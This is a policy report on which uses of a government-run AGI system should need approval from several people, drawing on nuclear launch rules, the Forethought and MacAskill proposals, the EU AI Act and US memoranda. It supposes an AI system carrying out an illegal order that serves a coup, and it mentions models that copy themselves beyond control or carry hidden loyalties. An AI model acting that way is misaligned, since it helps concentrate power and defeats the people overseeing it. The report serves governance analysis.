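# Which uses of a general-purpose AGI system should require multi-party approval

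## What does multi-party approval mean for an AGI system?

Multi-party approval is a rule that an action may go ahead only if a set number of separate people or bodies consent to it. Companies use it for large payments, which need a second signature, and armed forces use it for work on nuclear weapons. Each person or body whose consent counts is an approver. The trigger is the condition that makes their consent compulsory, such as a company payment above £10,000.

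An artificial general intelligence (AGI) system is an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A national AGI project builds or operates such a system under government ownership, direction or contractual control. Several published proposals would require more than one person to consent to the most dangerous uses of an AGI system. It is hard to specify which uses should need this approval, because a system that can do almost any intellectual task has almost no typical use.

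### The two-person rule and the decision to launch

Nuclear weapons are the familiar model for multi-party approval. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people at any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* aims to ensure that no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive.

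The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) applied the principle to specific areas. Each unit marked out "no-lone zones", where nobody could work without a second qualified person. In a team of three or more, one member could enter a lavatory inside the zone, out of the others' sight, if it gave no access to the weapon. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an online reference article, describes how missile silos also enforce the rule physically, with launch keys so far apart that one person cannot turn both in time.

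The US president, however, decides alone whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that he needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress, and that neither can overrule him.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, follows a nuclear launch order from the president to the missile crews. The president reads a code from a card to a military command centre, which only proves who he is. Staff at the centre turn his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which they can send within a minute. Launch crews take their own codes from a safe, compare them with the message, and turn their keys at the set time. A squadron of fifty land-based missiles has five crews of two officers, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. The missiles would therefore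 launch even if six of the ten officers refused, and nobody could call them back. The crews check that the order is genuine but are not asked whether it is wise.

Officers have some room for judgement and a duty to refuse an illegal order. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president had called unexpectedly, he would first have wanted to know why they were discussing nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about President Nixon's behaviour that he told military officials to seek approval from him or Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. This was a kind of multi-party approval, but Schlesinger improvised it and it had no legal basis.

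Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike usually argue that an attack would leave too little time to consult others. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about thirty minutes, and some analysts think a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. This argument is weaker when no attack is under way. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills on first use, including one that would require the defence secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

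A government that copied the two-person rule for its AGI system would be protected against a rogue operator, but it would have very little protection against a head of government who gave both operators the same improper order. For AGI systems, multi-party approval has to apply to the decision itself as well as to the people who carry it out.

### Why anyone wants several approvers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, starts from the point that even leaders with sole legal authority have usually needed many other people. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order they think illegitimate. They can also resist less openly by carrying out an instruction slowly, interpreting it narrowly, or telling someone outside about it.

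In *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, Forethought cites various South Korean military commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, and judges that their refusal probably prevented something worse. Forethought covers the episode in one sentence and doesn't name the orders or explain what would have happened if the commanders had obeyed, so the example illustrates the argument but is weak evidence for it.

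An AI system that did those commanders' work might comply. Forethought describes how this could happen without anyone planning a coup. A military under pressure from a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. Its officials have the system trained to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. Later the head of state gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the system carries it out. The robots would not have to replace every soldier, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

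Multi-party approval would restore some of the lost opportunities for people to refuse. For military AI, Forethought recommends that orders either pass through several officials in the normal chain of command or require approval from several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto the orders. Little of this is in place. According to Forethought, a Defense Department directive that the government could withdraw at any time covers autonomous weapons in the United States, and no regulation specifically covers general-purpose AI systems in the military.

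Approvers are an imperfect substitute for the people they replace. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd can see the crowd, and he can refuse without a definition of which orders deserve a second look. A leader also cannot know in advance which of several thousand soldiers will refuse. Approvers see only what is sent to them when an order triggers a review, so even principled approvers cannot stop an order that doesn't trigger one. The leader may well have had a say in choosing them, too.

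Another remedy is to train the system itself to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought also recommends this, but concedes that the law is often unclear in exactly the crises that matter, and that some steps towards a coup may break no law. In such cases a government might reasonably want several people to review what the system is about to do, though a drafter will struggle to describe in advance what they should look at.

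### A launch compared with a request

Suppose a government owns a national AGI project whose system handles one million requests a day for forty agencies. A request is one instruction from an official or an agency's software, however much work it sets off. The system therefore receives nearly twelve requests a second, and each agency sends an average of 25,000 a day. On an ordinary morning, the tax office asks the system to trace taxpayers who have moved house and write to them. The health ministry asks for a forecast of hospital admissions, an army supply unit asks for the cheapest route for a convoy of lorries, and the interior ministry asks for the home addresses that match a list of telephone numbers.

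A nuclear launch takes years of planning, but it happens only when officers turn keys, so a rule can require multi-party approval at that moment. By contrast, if someone in the invented government wanted to put loyal troops around parliament, the AGI system might receive several hundred requests from half a dozen agencies about fuel, duty rosters, road closures and radio frequencies, none of which would by itself be the seizure of parliament.

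Nuclear launches are also rare. The United States has used nuclear weapons in war twice, both times in August 1945, so a rule requiring ten signatures would have added almost no work in any year since. But if an AGI system receives a million requests a day, a rule that applies to only one request in a thousand would still send the approvers a thousand cases a day.

No one can hide a launch for long either, because satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost instantly, as Knight-Boyle describes. An AGI system's output, by contrast, is often a memo, a ranked list or a piece of code that may never leave the office where it was requested. Forethought warns that coup-related misuse may not be recognisable from a single session, and that some patterns might appear only over many sessions.

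Finally, a nuclear strike has no everyday use. The closest innocent activity is a test flight with a dummy warhead, and Department of Defense staff can confirm that the test assembly is not a nuclear weapon by examining seals and markings and taking radiation readings. No instrument can show whether a request to an AGI system is innocent. An official who asks for the weak points in a computer network may want to repair them or break in through them, and the search is the same in both cases. The interior ministry's telephone numbers might belong to witnesses of a crime or to people who went on a march.

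The two-person rule covers nearly everything that anyone does to a weapon, so there was never a need to sort harmless acts from harmful ones. If a government treated its AGI system like a no-lone zone and required a second person for every request, it would need a second person a million times a day, mostly for harmless tasks such as writing letters for the tax office.

### Three questions and three treatments

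A rule on multi-party approval has to specify what triggers it, who can approve, and how the project enforces the requirement. Nuclear rules address each of these separately. Under the US Air Force instruction, work inside a no-lone zone triggered the requirement for two people. The service had to have certified both as reliable, trained them in nuclear safety and assigned them to the task. In a silo, the keys are placed too far apart for one person to turn both at once.

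Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A project could put its system behind a lock that opens only with codes from five ministers and a judge, but the lock would not stop a request that the approval rule did not cover. This report is about the trigger, and covers the choice of approvers and the engineering of locks only where they change what a trigger can do.

A rule also has to separate uses that need approval from those that are free and those that are banned. Any official with access should be able to make a free request without asking anyone, although the system may keep a record. A banned use should stay banned even if every approver says yes. The Department of Defense manual contains both approval requirements and bans. Two qualified people may carry out authorised work on a live weapon, but they may not use it for training or to track down a fault, even if they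 both agree, unless a specific safety rule allows it.

The difference between requiring approval for a use and banning it matters most when the approvers want the same thing. For example, five ministers from one party might all agree to have the system plan that party's election campaign, which would not reassure the opposition. Requiring more approvers does little good if the likely approvers share the same temptation.

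Logging a use for later review falls between free use and prior approval. For AI research that could serve good or bad ends, Forethought suggests two possible rules. The first would allow the work by default, log it, and have someone later check the log against the researcher's official duties. The second would have the system refuse until several people had signed off. Under the first rule, nobody has to approve the work beforehand, so its safety depends on whether someone reads the log in time to act on it.

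Wherever a government draws these lines, a trigger can be too broad or too narrow. A rule that covered every search for a home address would delay harmless actions, such as the tax office sending letters. A rule that covered only "surveillance of political opponents" would miss the interior ministry's list of marchers, which the rule's drafters wanted to catch, because no official would describe the request that way.

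## Which decisions do published AGI proposals reserve for several parties?

A government could base its list of AGI uses that need several approvers on existing proposals. Five from 2025 and 2026 cover much of the range. The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for a multinational project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes internal checks for a project under direct US government control. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, and Forethought's later list of policy ideas deal more directly with what governments do with AI. The fifth is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies, which the law firm Crowell & Moring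 summarizes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

In the table below, a model specification is a written description of how an AI system should behave, and the developer trains the system to follow it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Proposal | Decisions covered | Who consents | Majority needed | Not covered |
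|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" | Nine major decisions, including limits on the model specification, deployment and release of weights | Member countries, with votes in proportion to equity | Two-thirds of votes; in the summary, also two-thirds of founding members | Particular uses after deployment |
| Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features | Training, internal deployment, wider access for the system, restarting after a pause | A board of technical experts | Supermajority; simple majority for reversible decisions | Strategic uses |
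| Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* | Orders to large groups of autonomous weapons; AI research with good and bad uses | Several officials or project members | None given | Prior consent for most cyber and strategy work |
| Forethought's policy list | Autonomous weapons | Not specified | None given | Approvers for surveillance and for general-purpose systems |
| White House accord, in Crowell & Moring's account | None; companies adopt controls and audits | Nobody; auditors and a board committee review | None | Government uses |

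### Counting votes in the Intelsat plan

MacAskill models his proposal on Intelsat, the organisation that governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would own the AGI project and hire one or more companies to build the system. MacAskill counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

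The draft treaty contains nine major decisions:

- which company should develop the system
- what constraints to put on the model specification
- when to deploy a model
- whether to pass intellectual property to a private company
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to exclude a country or company that wants to join and accepts the rules
- whether a non-member is "in good standing", which broadly means that it has not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member
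- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

Everything else needs a simple majority. Votes are proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52% of it, so it could settle any of these questions alone, including ordinary decisions about how to use a deployed system. MacAskill accepts this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise, and because it makes decisions faster.

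Major decisions are supposed to be different, but whether they are depends on who votes. The eight other founders would together hold 15% of the equity, and countries in good standing would hold 10%. The project would sell another 23% in stages to other members, including companies, but companies would get no vote.

If every share carried a vote, the United States, with 52%, would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The other founders' combined 15% would be just enough. If those founders held equal shares, any one of them could block the proposal by refusing, unless other shareholders made up the difference.

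If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52/77 of those votes, or 67.5%, and would meet the two-thirds threshold alone. Companies would need to buy only 22 of the 23 percentage points for this to happen, because 52/78 is exactly two-thirds.

The same could happen before any company bought a share, if unsold shares carry no vote. MacAskill also doesn't settle whether countries in good standing vote with their 10%. If they don't, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held 12 points.

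| Equity without a vote | Equity with a vote | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52.0% |
| The 10% for countries in good standing | 90% | 57.8% |
| The 23% for sale | 77% | 67.5% |
| Both | 67% | 77.6% |

All of this assumes that two-thirds means two-thirds of voting shares. If it means two-thirds of all equity, the United States would stay at 52% and need allies however many shares companies bought. Forethought's text doesn't specify which. MacAskill's summary gives the United States 52% of votes, which fits a count of all equity, but he also ties votes to equity while denying votes to some equity holders.

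In the summary, a major decision also needs agreement from two-thirds of the founding members, counted by country. This condition would make the question much less important, because six of the nine founders would have to agree and the United States would need to persuade at least five others. MacAskill left it out of the draft treaty, where two-thirds of the vote share is enough.

The omission may be an oversight, but it could undo the plan's main check on American power. If the draft treaty were adopted unchanged and companies bought the shares for sale, the United States could by itself amend the treaty and rewrite the constraints on the model specification. MacAskill wants those constraints partly to keep the system from being loyal to any single country.

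Under MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing would receive commitments that nobody will use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty or persecute people in their territory. These commitments are among the plan's few limits on use. But enforcing an agreement is a major decision, and the other shareholders have at most 48% of the votes, so they could never enforce one against the United States. For that case, MacAskill relies on physical safeguards. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

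### A board that judges safety but not strategy

Hastings-Woodhouse assumes a national AGI project under direct US government control. By AGI she means AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. Congress would give a civilian-led board of technical experts the legal power to stop the project at set checkpoints.

She suggests that the board vote at four points: before the main training run; after that run, before the further training that shapes how the model behaves; before anyone uses the model inside the project; and whenever the project wants to give the model access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the next step is safe), and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

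For the board's other decisions, Hastings-Woodhouse bases the required majority on whether members could reverse them. A simple majority might approve a new testing method or change the project's reporting rules. The board would need a supermajority to start using a newly trained model internally or to resume training after a pause. It can repeal a bad reporting rule, but it may be unable to regain control of a model that has copied itself elsewhere.

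She doesn't specify the size of the supermajority, which would matter on a board like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the bodies she suggests copying. That board, which oversees US nuclear weapons facilities, has up to five members, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. On a similar board, three members of one party could carry any simple majority vote, but with a threshold of four they would need another member's support.

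Hastings-Woodhouse would require multi-party approval to continue the project but would let one person stop it, at least for a while. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, with more senior approval needed for longer pauses, and the president could order a halt alone. She recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt, but thinks a short, mistaken pause is probably the smaller risk.

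She would keep the board out of strategic uses of the system as far as possible. A board that also controlled those uses would itself concentrate power, so she leaves such decisions to a geopolitics division and the wider policy establishment. She does not say how many people there would have to agree.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that safety and strategy overlap. If the government wanted the system to forecast a rival's behaviour, the board could test how often the system makes things up. The board would be less able to judge whether a forecast might cause the event it predicts, or how the rival would react if it learned of the forecast.

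The same gap would exist for surveillance. If the interior ministry wanted to search for marchers' home addresses, the board would vote on connecting the system to the address register, because the connection would give it new data. Board members would ask whether the system was safe to connect. Once they approved the connection, officials could look up a thousand marchers without asking the board again.

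The board could still approve a model for some internal purposes and refuse it for others, and the project would need the board's approval for its plan to automate AI research. Approval by purpose is therefore possible, at least when the users are the project's own researchers and the purposes are few enough to list.

### Rules that start from what a system can do

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, comes closest to regulating the use of a finished system. It focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, and sets out separate rules for military, cyber, AI research and general strategic capabilities.

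Forethought would put an autonomous factory under oversight because of what it could produce, whatever its owners intended. Their stated purpose is a poor guide to danger, since a factory that makes general-purpose drones for farmers might be able to switch to weapons quickly and discreetly.

The proposed safeguards differ by capability, and many involve oversight or monitoring rather than approval. Several people might have to consent to orders for large groups of autonomous weapons and to some AI research. For powerful military research, Forethought proposes oversight by both the legislature and the executive, and for cyber work, it proposes having several people monitor and review what the system does.

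For general strategy, the main remedy is to share the capability. A president with a superhuman political adviser has a great advantage over the opposition, but loses much of it if the opposition has the same adviser. Where a government won't make the capability public, Forethought would give it to legislators from several parties, auditors and other trusted people, or at least let them monitor its use. Sharing avoids having to decide which requests for political advice are suspicious. It would work poorly for surveillance, because letting the opposition search an address register too would only let more people abuse it.

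Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would prefer to avoid a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because no outside developer would have the skill to check its systems for hidden loyalties and the whole government might depend on one supplier. If a country centralises anyway, they want legislative committees and courts to oversee the project, ideally with allied countries. They also want formal rules against using the system for the gain of a person or party, and a structure in which no individual can decide too much alone. They don't specify which decisions should require several people or how many must agree to each. They call their rules preliminary and say they are very unsure which would work best.

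In its 2026 policy list, Forethought includes multi-party authorisation as one of several ways to stop a government turning autonomous weapons on domestic opponents, alongside limits on where the weapons work and how much force one person can command, but it doesn't fill in the details. For surveillance, Forethought suggests updating existing rules, such as those on data that agencies obtain through brokers, and doesn't mention approvers.

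In the same list, Forethought also asks for a template for a government-led AI project, with a governance board drawn from several groups, mandatory outside audits and clauses that make powers expire. Forethought expects a government to design such a project during a crisis, when officials will use whatever plan already exists. The request suggests that Forethought thinks there is no adequate plan yet.

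### The accord, the bills and other charters

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers of oversight, according to Crowell & Moring. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

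Several parties are involved here, but nothing has to wait for their approval. Neither Crowell & Moring nor Business Standard mentions a list of government uses. The areas the companies agreed to monitor include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. A ministry's use of a properly working model to identify protesters would not obviously fall under any of these.

A bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would require federal approval before anyone deployed an advanced AI system (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). A new department would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would decide what counts as advanced (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026). A company would therefore need outside permission,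 but a single official could make the government's decision. The bill's prospects improved when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, although Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Another Sanders plan, described in PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, comes closer to multi-party approval. The government would take half the stock of the largest AI companies, with voting shares and equal representation on their boards. If that means half the seats, neither the government nor the private owners could win a board vote without the other. But boards choose strategies and products, and would see very few of the requests that officials later send to a system.

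Two academic proposals also focus on ownership and release. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, imagines a public company whose shares might carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. The company would choose its customers and set limits on what they may do, and the host government could block a deployment. Bostrom does not cover the detailed rules that governments would make about use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that regulators might eventually approve the largest training runs in advance and then decide whether a high-risk model may be deployed.

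### Why release is easier to regulate than use

These proposals define approval for building and releasing a system much more fully than approval for using it. Belfield's case for regulating training helps to explain why. Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, they do so once or twice a year, and each run takes months in a large data centre. A regulator can also set a numerical threshold, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, which was the emerging standard when Belfield wrote. Deployment also normally happens on a particular date, and somebody has to decide on it. Training and deployment are therefore occasional, separate decisions, like a missile launch, whereas a deployed system might receive a million requests a day.

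Hastings-Woodhouse and MacAskill don't discuss approval for daily use, but this is weak evidence that they think it needs none, partly because they focus on other problems. Hastings-Woodhouse is mainly worried about losing control of the system, and sets aside the concentration of power as a separate problem. MacAskill has to persuade nine governments to share a project, so he concentrates on what each would own and what it could veto.

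*AI-Enabled Coups* is the main exception. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that particular uses might need several people's consent, but they don't specify how many people, or how large a group of weapons has to be before the rule applies. None of the five proposals names an approver for domestic surveillance.

MacAskill's founders would still have a great deal of power over daily use, because they vote on constraints in the model specification, and a single vote could settle what the system will refuse in every later request. A blanket refusal works well for anything that should always be forbidden. But if the system refused every search for the addresses behind telephone numbers, the police could not use it to find witnesses. The founders could instead have the system trained to pause and ask for several approvals in such cases, but they would first have to specify which requests require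 them.

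## Should the trigger be a list of uses or a threshold of effects?

A drafter can describe the requests that need several approvals by what officials want the system to do, or by what is likely to happen as a result. A use category is a trigger defined by the kind of activity, and a government would normally put several of them into a list. For the invented government with a million requests a day, the clause might read:

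> Five of the seven approvers must consent before the system may choose targets for an attack, search for the home address of a named person, or assess public officials for promotion, transfer or dismissal.

An effect threshold is a trigger defined by the size or kind of consequence, whatever the activity:

> Five of the seven approvers must consent to any request likely to deprive more than 500 people of their job, home or liberty, move more than £50 million, or weaken the power of courts, legislators or voters to check the government.

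A list is easier to follow than a threshold. An official can check a request against it before sending it, and an auditor who repeats the check a year later should get the same answer. But a list covers only the uses its drafters thought of. Few people writing one in 2015 would have included an AI system holding private conversations with a million voters at once. Officials also have an incentive to rename listed uses, so they may call an assessment of staff for dismissal "workforce planning".

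The effect threshold could cover the million conversations even if no drafter had imagined them, and renaming them would not change their effect. But someone has to forecast that effect, and the person who knows most about it is usually the official who wants the request approved.

### When precision in advance pays

This choice resembles the one in law between rules and standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, because the legislature decides what is allowed before anyone drives. If the law instead bans driving at an unreasonable speed, it is a standard, and a court decides afterwards what was unreasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that rules usually take more effort to write, while standards take more effort to use, because each person has to work out what the standard requires and a judge later has to do it again. People are also more likely to obey a rule if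 they can easily find out how it applies to them.

Whether a precise list or a vague effects clause takes less work depends on how many doubtful requests there are. Suppose the list takes 10,000 hours to draft and six minutes to apply to each doubtful request, while the effects clause takes 500 hours to draft and two hours to apply. The list takes 9,500 more hours to draft but saves 1.9 hours per doubtful request, so it saves time overall after 5,000 of them. If one request in a thousand is doubtful, the invented government gets 1,000 doubtful requests a day and reaches 5,000 in five days. It would need about 250 people working eight-hour days to apply the effects clause, and thirteen to apply the list. For a decision that comes up twice a year, the list would take 2,500 years to make up the extra drafting time.

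This leaves out the harm done by wrong answers. A rule fixed in advance may be too broad or too narrow. Precise rules therefore work best for frequent uses that drafters can foresee.

An effect threshold also lacks one of a standard's usual advantages, which is hindsight. Kaplow's judge applies a standard after someone has acted, and often knows how it turned out. Approvers have to do the laborious work of applying a standard beforehand. Putting a number in the clause doesn't solve this, because approvers can't measure how many people will lose their jobs because of a memo the way a driver can measure speed.

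### What could a threshold measure?

Some effects are easier to forecast than others, and some are easier to disguise.

| Measure | What approvers can know beforehand | How an official could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | How many people the request names, but not how many it will harm | Divide the group, or describe it without names |
| Money | What the system itself will pay out, but rarely later gains and losses | Divide the payment, or have a contractor make it |
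| Force | Which weapons the system can command, but not the casualties | Ask only for a plan, and have people carry it out |
| Reversibility | Whether a backup or a right of appeal exists, but not whether it will work in time | Call a permanent measure temporary |
| Shift in political control | Very little | Present it as an administrative reform |
| Compute used (the amount of calculation) | A close estimate | Use a smaller model, or divide the job |

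Approvers can know what a request contains and what the system has access to, but not what people will do with the answer. A shift in political control is therefore the hardest effect to forecast, although it is the effect a rule against coups most needs to catch.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to the harm in a single request. Suppose the system reads 3,000 personnel files to choose whom to purge, using a model with a trillion parameters. If each file is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), the job takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. Forecasting the weather could easily take more. The threshold European law uses to identify the most capable models is 10^25 operations, more than 800,000 times as many as this job takes.

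Reversibility is more useful, at least for the few large decisions that Hastings-Woodhouse would give her board. With ordinary requests, the harm is often that somebody has learned something, which can't be undone. If the ministry deletes a list of marchers' addresses, the officials who read it may still remember the names.

### The European list

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains both a list and a numerical threshold. The list, Annex III, covers uses in eight areas, including employment, policing, migration and elections. A system intended for a listed use is normally "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so much of a national AGI project's work would fall outside it.

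High-risk status does not usually mean that several people must consent. A notable exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing and border control where the law considers it disproportionate.

Article 6(3) of the Act provides a way off the list. A system on the list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. This can apply to a system that

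- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review
- does preparatory work for an assessment

The provider makes this judgment itself and must document its reasons, but a system that profiles people always stays high-risk. The drafters evidently saw that "preparatory work" could excuse a great deal, since almost anything an adviser does is preparation for someone else's decision.

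For general-purpose models, the Act relies on compute instead of a list of uses. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before it starts. But the threshold only identifies powerful models and doesn't distinguish between requests to the same model.

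Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Annex III duties were due to follow in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Nobody yet knows how often providers will claim the exemption, or how many of their claims will be upheld if challenged.

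### Two American definitions

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, combined a list with an effects test in its 2025 memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). Under the memorandum, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of six interests. These include civil liberties, health and safety, access to government services, and critical infrastructure, but none directly concerns who holds political power.

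OMB then lists fifteen categories of use that it presumes are high-impact, from traffic control to monitoring social media for the police. An agency official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can reopen the question at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons where the law allows. Uses not on the list can still be high-impact if they meet the definition.

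For high-impact uses, M-25-21 requires testing, an impact assessment, a review by someone who did not help develop the system, and a signature from the person who accepts the risk. Because it requires only one signature, the memorandum is a model for a trigger but not for multi-party approval. Small, short pilot projects are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from its rules on high-impact uses.

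The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) filled that gap for a time. It sorted uses into three groups: prohibited, high-impact, and affecting federal personnel. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or to remove humans from steps critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to interests such as national security, human rights or "democratic values". The framework also listed uses presumed to be high-impact, and department heads could add to the list. For decisions about federal personnel, the output had to be only a "significant basis", a lower bar.

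M-25-21 is still in force, but the framework almost certainly is not. The government wrote the framework to carry out a national security memorandum of October 2024. On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems that is as consistent as appropriate with rules like M-25-21. The government does not appear to have published one by early October.

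The White House memorandum currently bars national security agencies from using AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". That is a standard, so officials still have to decide which surveillance is unlawful. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy campaign group EPIC, objects that agencies no longer have concrete instructions.

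### Ranking 3,000 officials

Suppose an official in the invented government sends this request: "Rank these 3,000 officials by likely resistance to the new policy." He says he wants to know whom to brief first. He may well be telling the truth, because a ministry about to change how its staff work has good reason to ask who will object.

The sample list covers assessments "for promotion, transfer or dismissal", so a ranking for briefings falls outside it. The drafter could cover every assessment of officials, but then a department would need the consent of five approvers even to assess who needed spreadsheet training.

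The sample effect threshold doesn't clearly catch the request either. Nobody loses a job through the ranking alone. If the minister later dismisses the top fifty, that is still far fewer than 500, although the fifty might include the people who certify elections and audit the treasury. Whether the ranking weakens a check on the government depends on the policy, which the request does not describe. If the policy is to introduce new expenses software, resistance is a management problem, but if it is to ignore a court, resistance is one of the protections that multi-party approval should preserve.

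Another worry is that a ranking by resistance would show governments where to start if they wanted to replace employees with AI systems more loyal to the leadership. Forethought expects that some governments may automate work partly for this reason.

The existing laws would treat the request differently:

- **M-25-21** presumes that decisions on pay, discipline, termination and reassignment are high-impact, but only if the AI's output is a principal basis for them. The official could say that the ranking is background reading.
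- **The 2024 framework** would have been harder to avoid, because a "significant basis" was enough for personnel decisions. It also presumed that classifying someone as an "insider threat" was high-impact if this could affect their job. Its ban on profiling people for exercising their rights was weaker, since it applied only to profiling based "solely" on that. An official who added length of service to the ranking could argue that the ban no longer applied.
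- **The EU Act** lists systems intended to evaluate workers' behaviour. The official could call the ranking preparatory work, but that would fail, because predicting how named people will behave is profiling.

The European exception for profiling works because it depends on what the system does with the data, not what the official intends. A drafter could copy this by listing any request to "score or rank more than 100 named officials by expected opinions, loyalty or obedience", whatever the reason. That entry is easy to check beforehand, but it is much easier to write after seeing the request.

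### A hybrid and its weaknesses

A government could keep the list for uses it knows about and add an effects clause for the rest:

Uses on the list need approval, unless an official outside the requesting agency explains in writing why a particular request is harmless and sends the explanation to the approvers. Any other request needs approval if a reasonable official would expect it to have one of the effects in the schedule. The approvers review the list every six months. Four of the seven can add a use, but removing one takes five.

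This hybrid resembles M-25-21 with a fixed timetable for revision, and the EU Act also requires the Commission to consider changes to Annex III every year. If approvers in the hypothetical government can use the list to settle 950 of their 1,000 doubtful requests a day in six minutes each, and the other fifty take two hours each, the work takes 195 hours a day, compared with 2,000 under an effects clause alone. The third clause lets approvers add entries to the list based on what they learn from those fifty cases.

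The hybrid still depends on somebody noticing the fifty. Officials with a list in front of them may assume that anything missing from it needs no approval, and so never apply the effects clause. General-purpose tools make this more likely. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) says it is impractical for agencies to report every use of off-the-shelf AI separately. They may instead certify once a year that such uses exist, and report only the high-impact ones one by one. An AGI system could appear in such an inventory as a single office assistant, even if one of its million daily requests was to rank 3,000 officials. The hybrid therefore needs a reliable way to decide who applies the effects clause.

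Numerical thresholds in the schedule create another loophole. If the rule applies only above 500 named people, someone could avoid it by making six requests covering 500 officials each, unless the rule counts the requests together.

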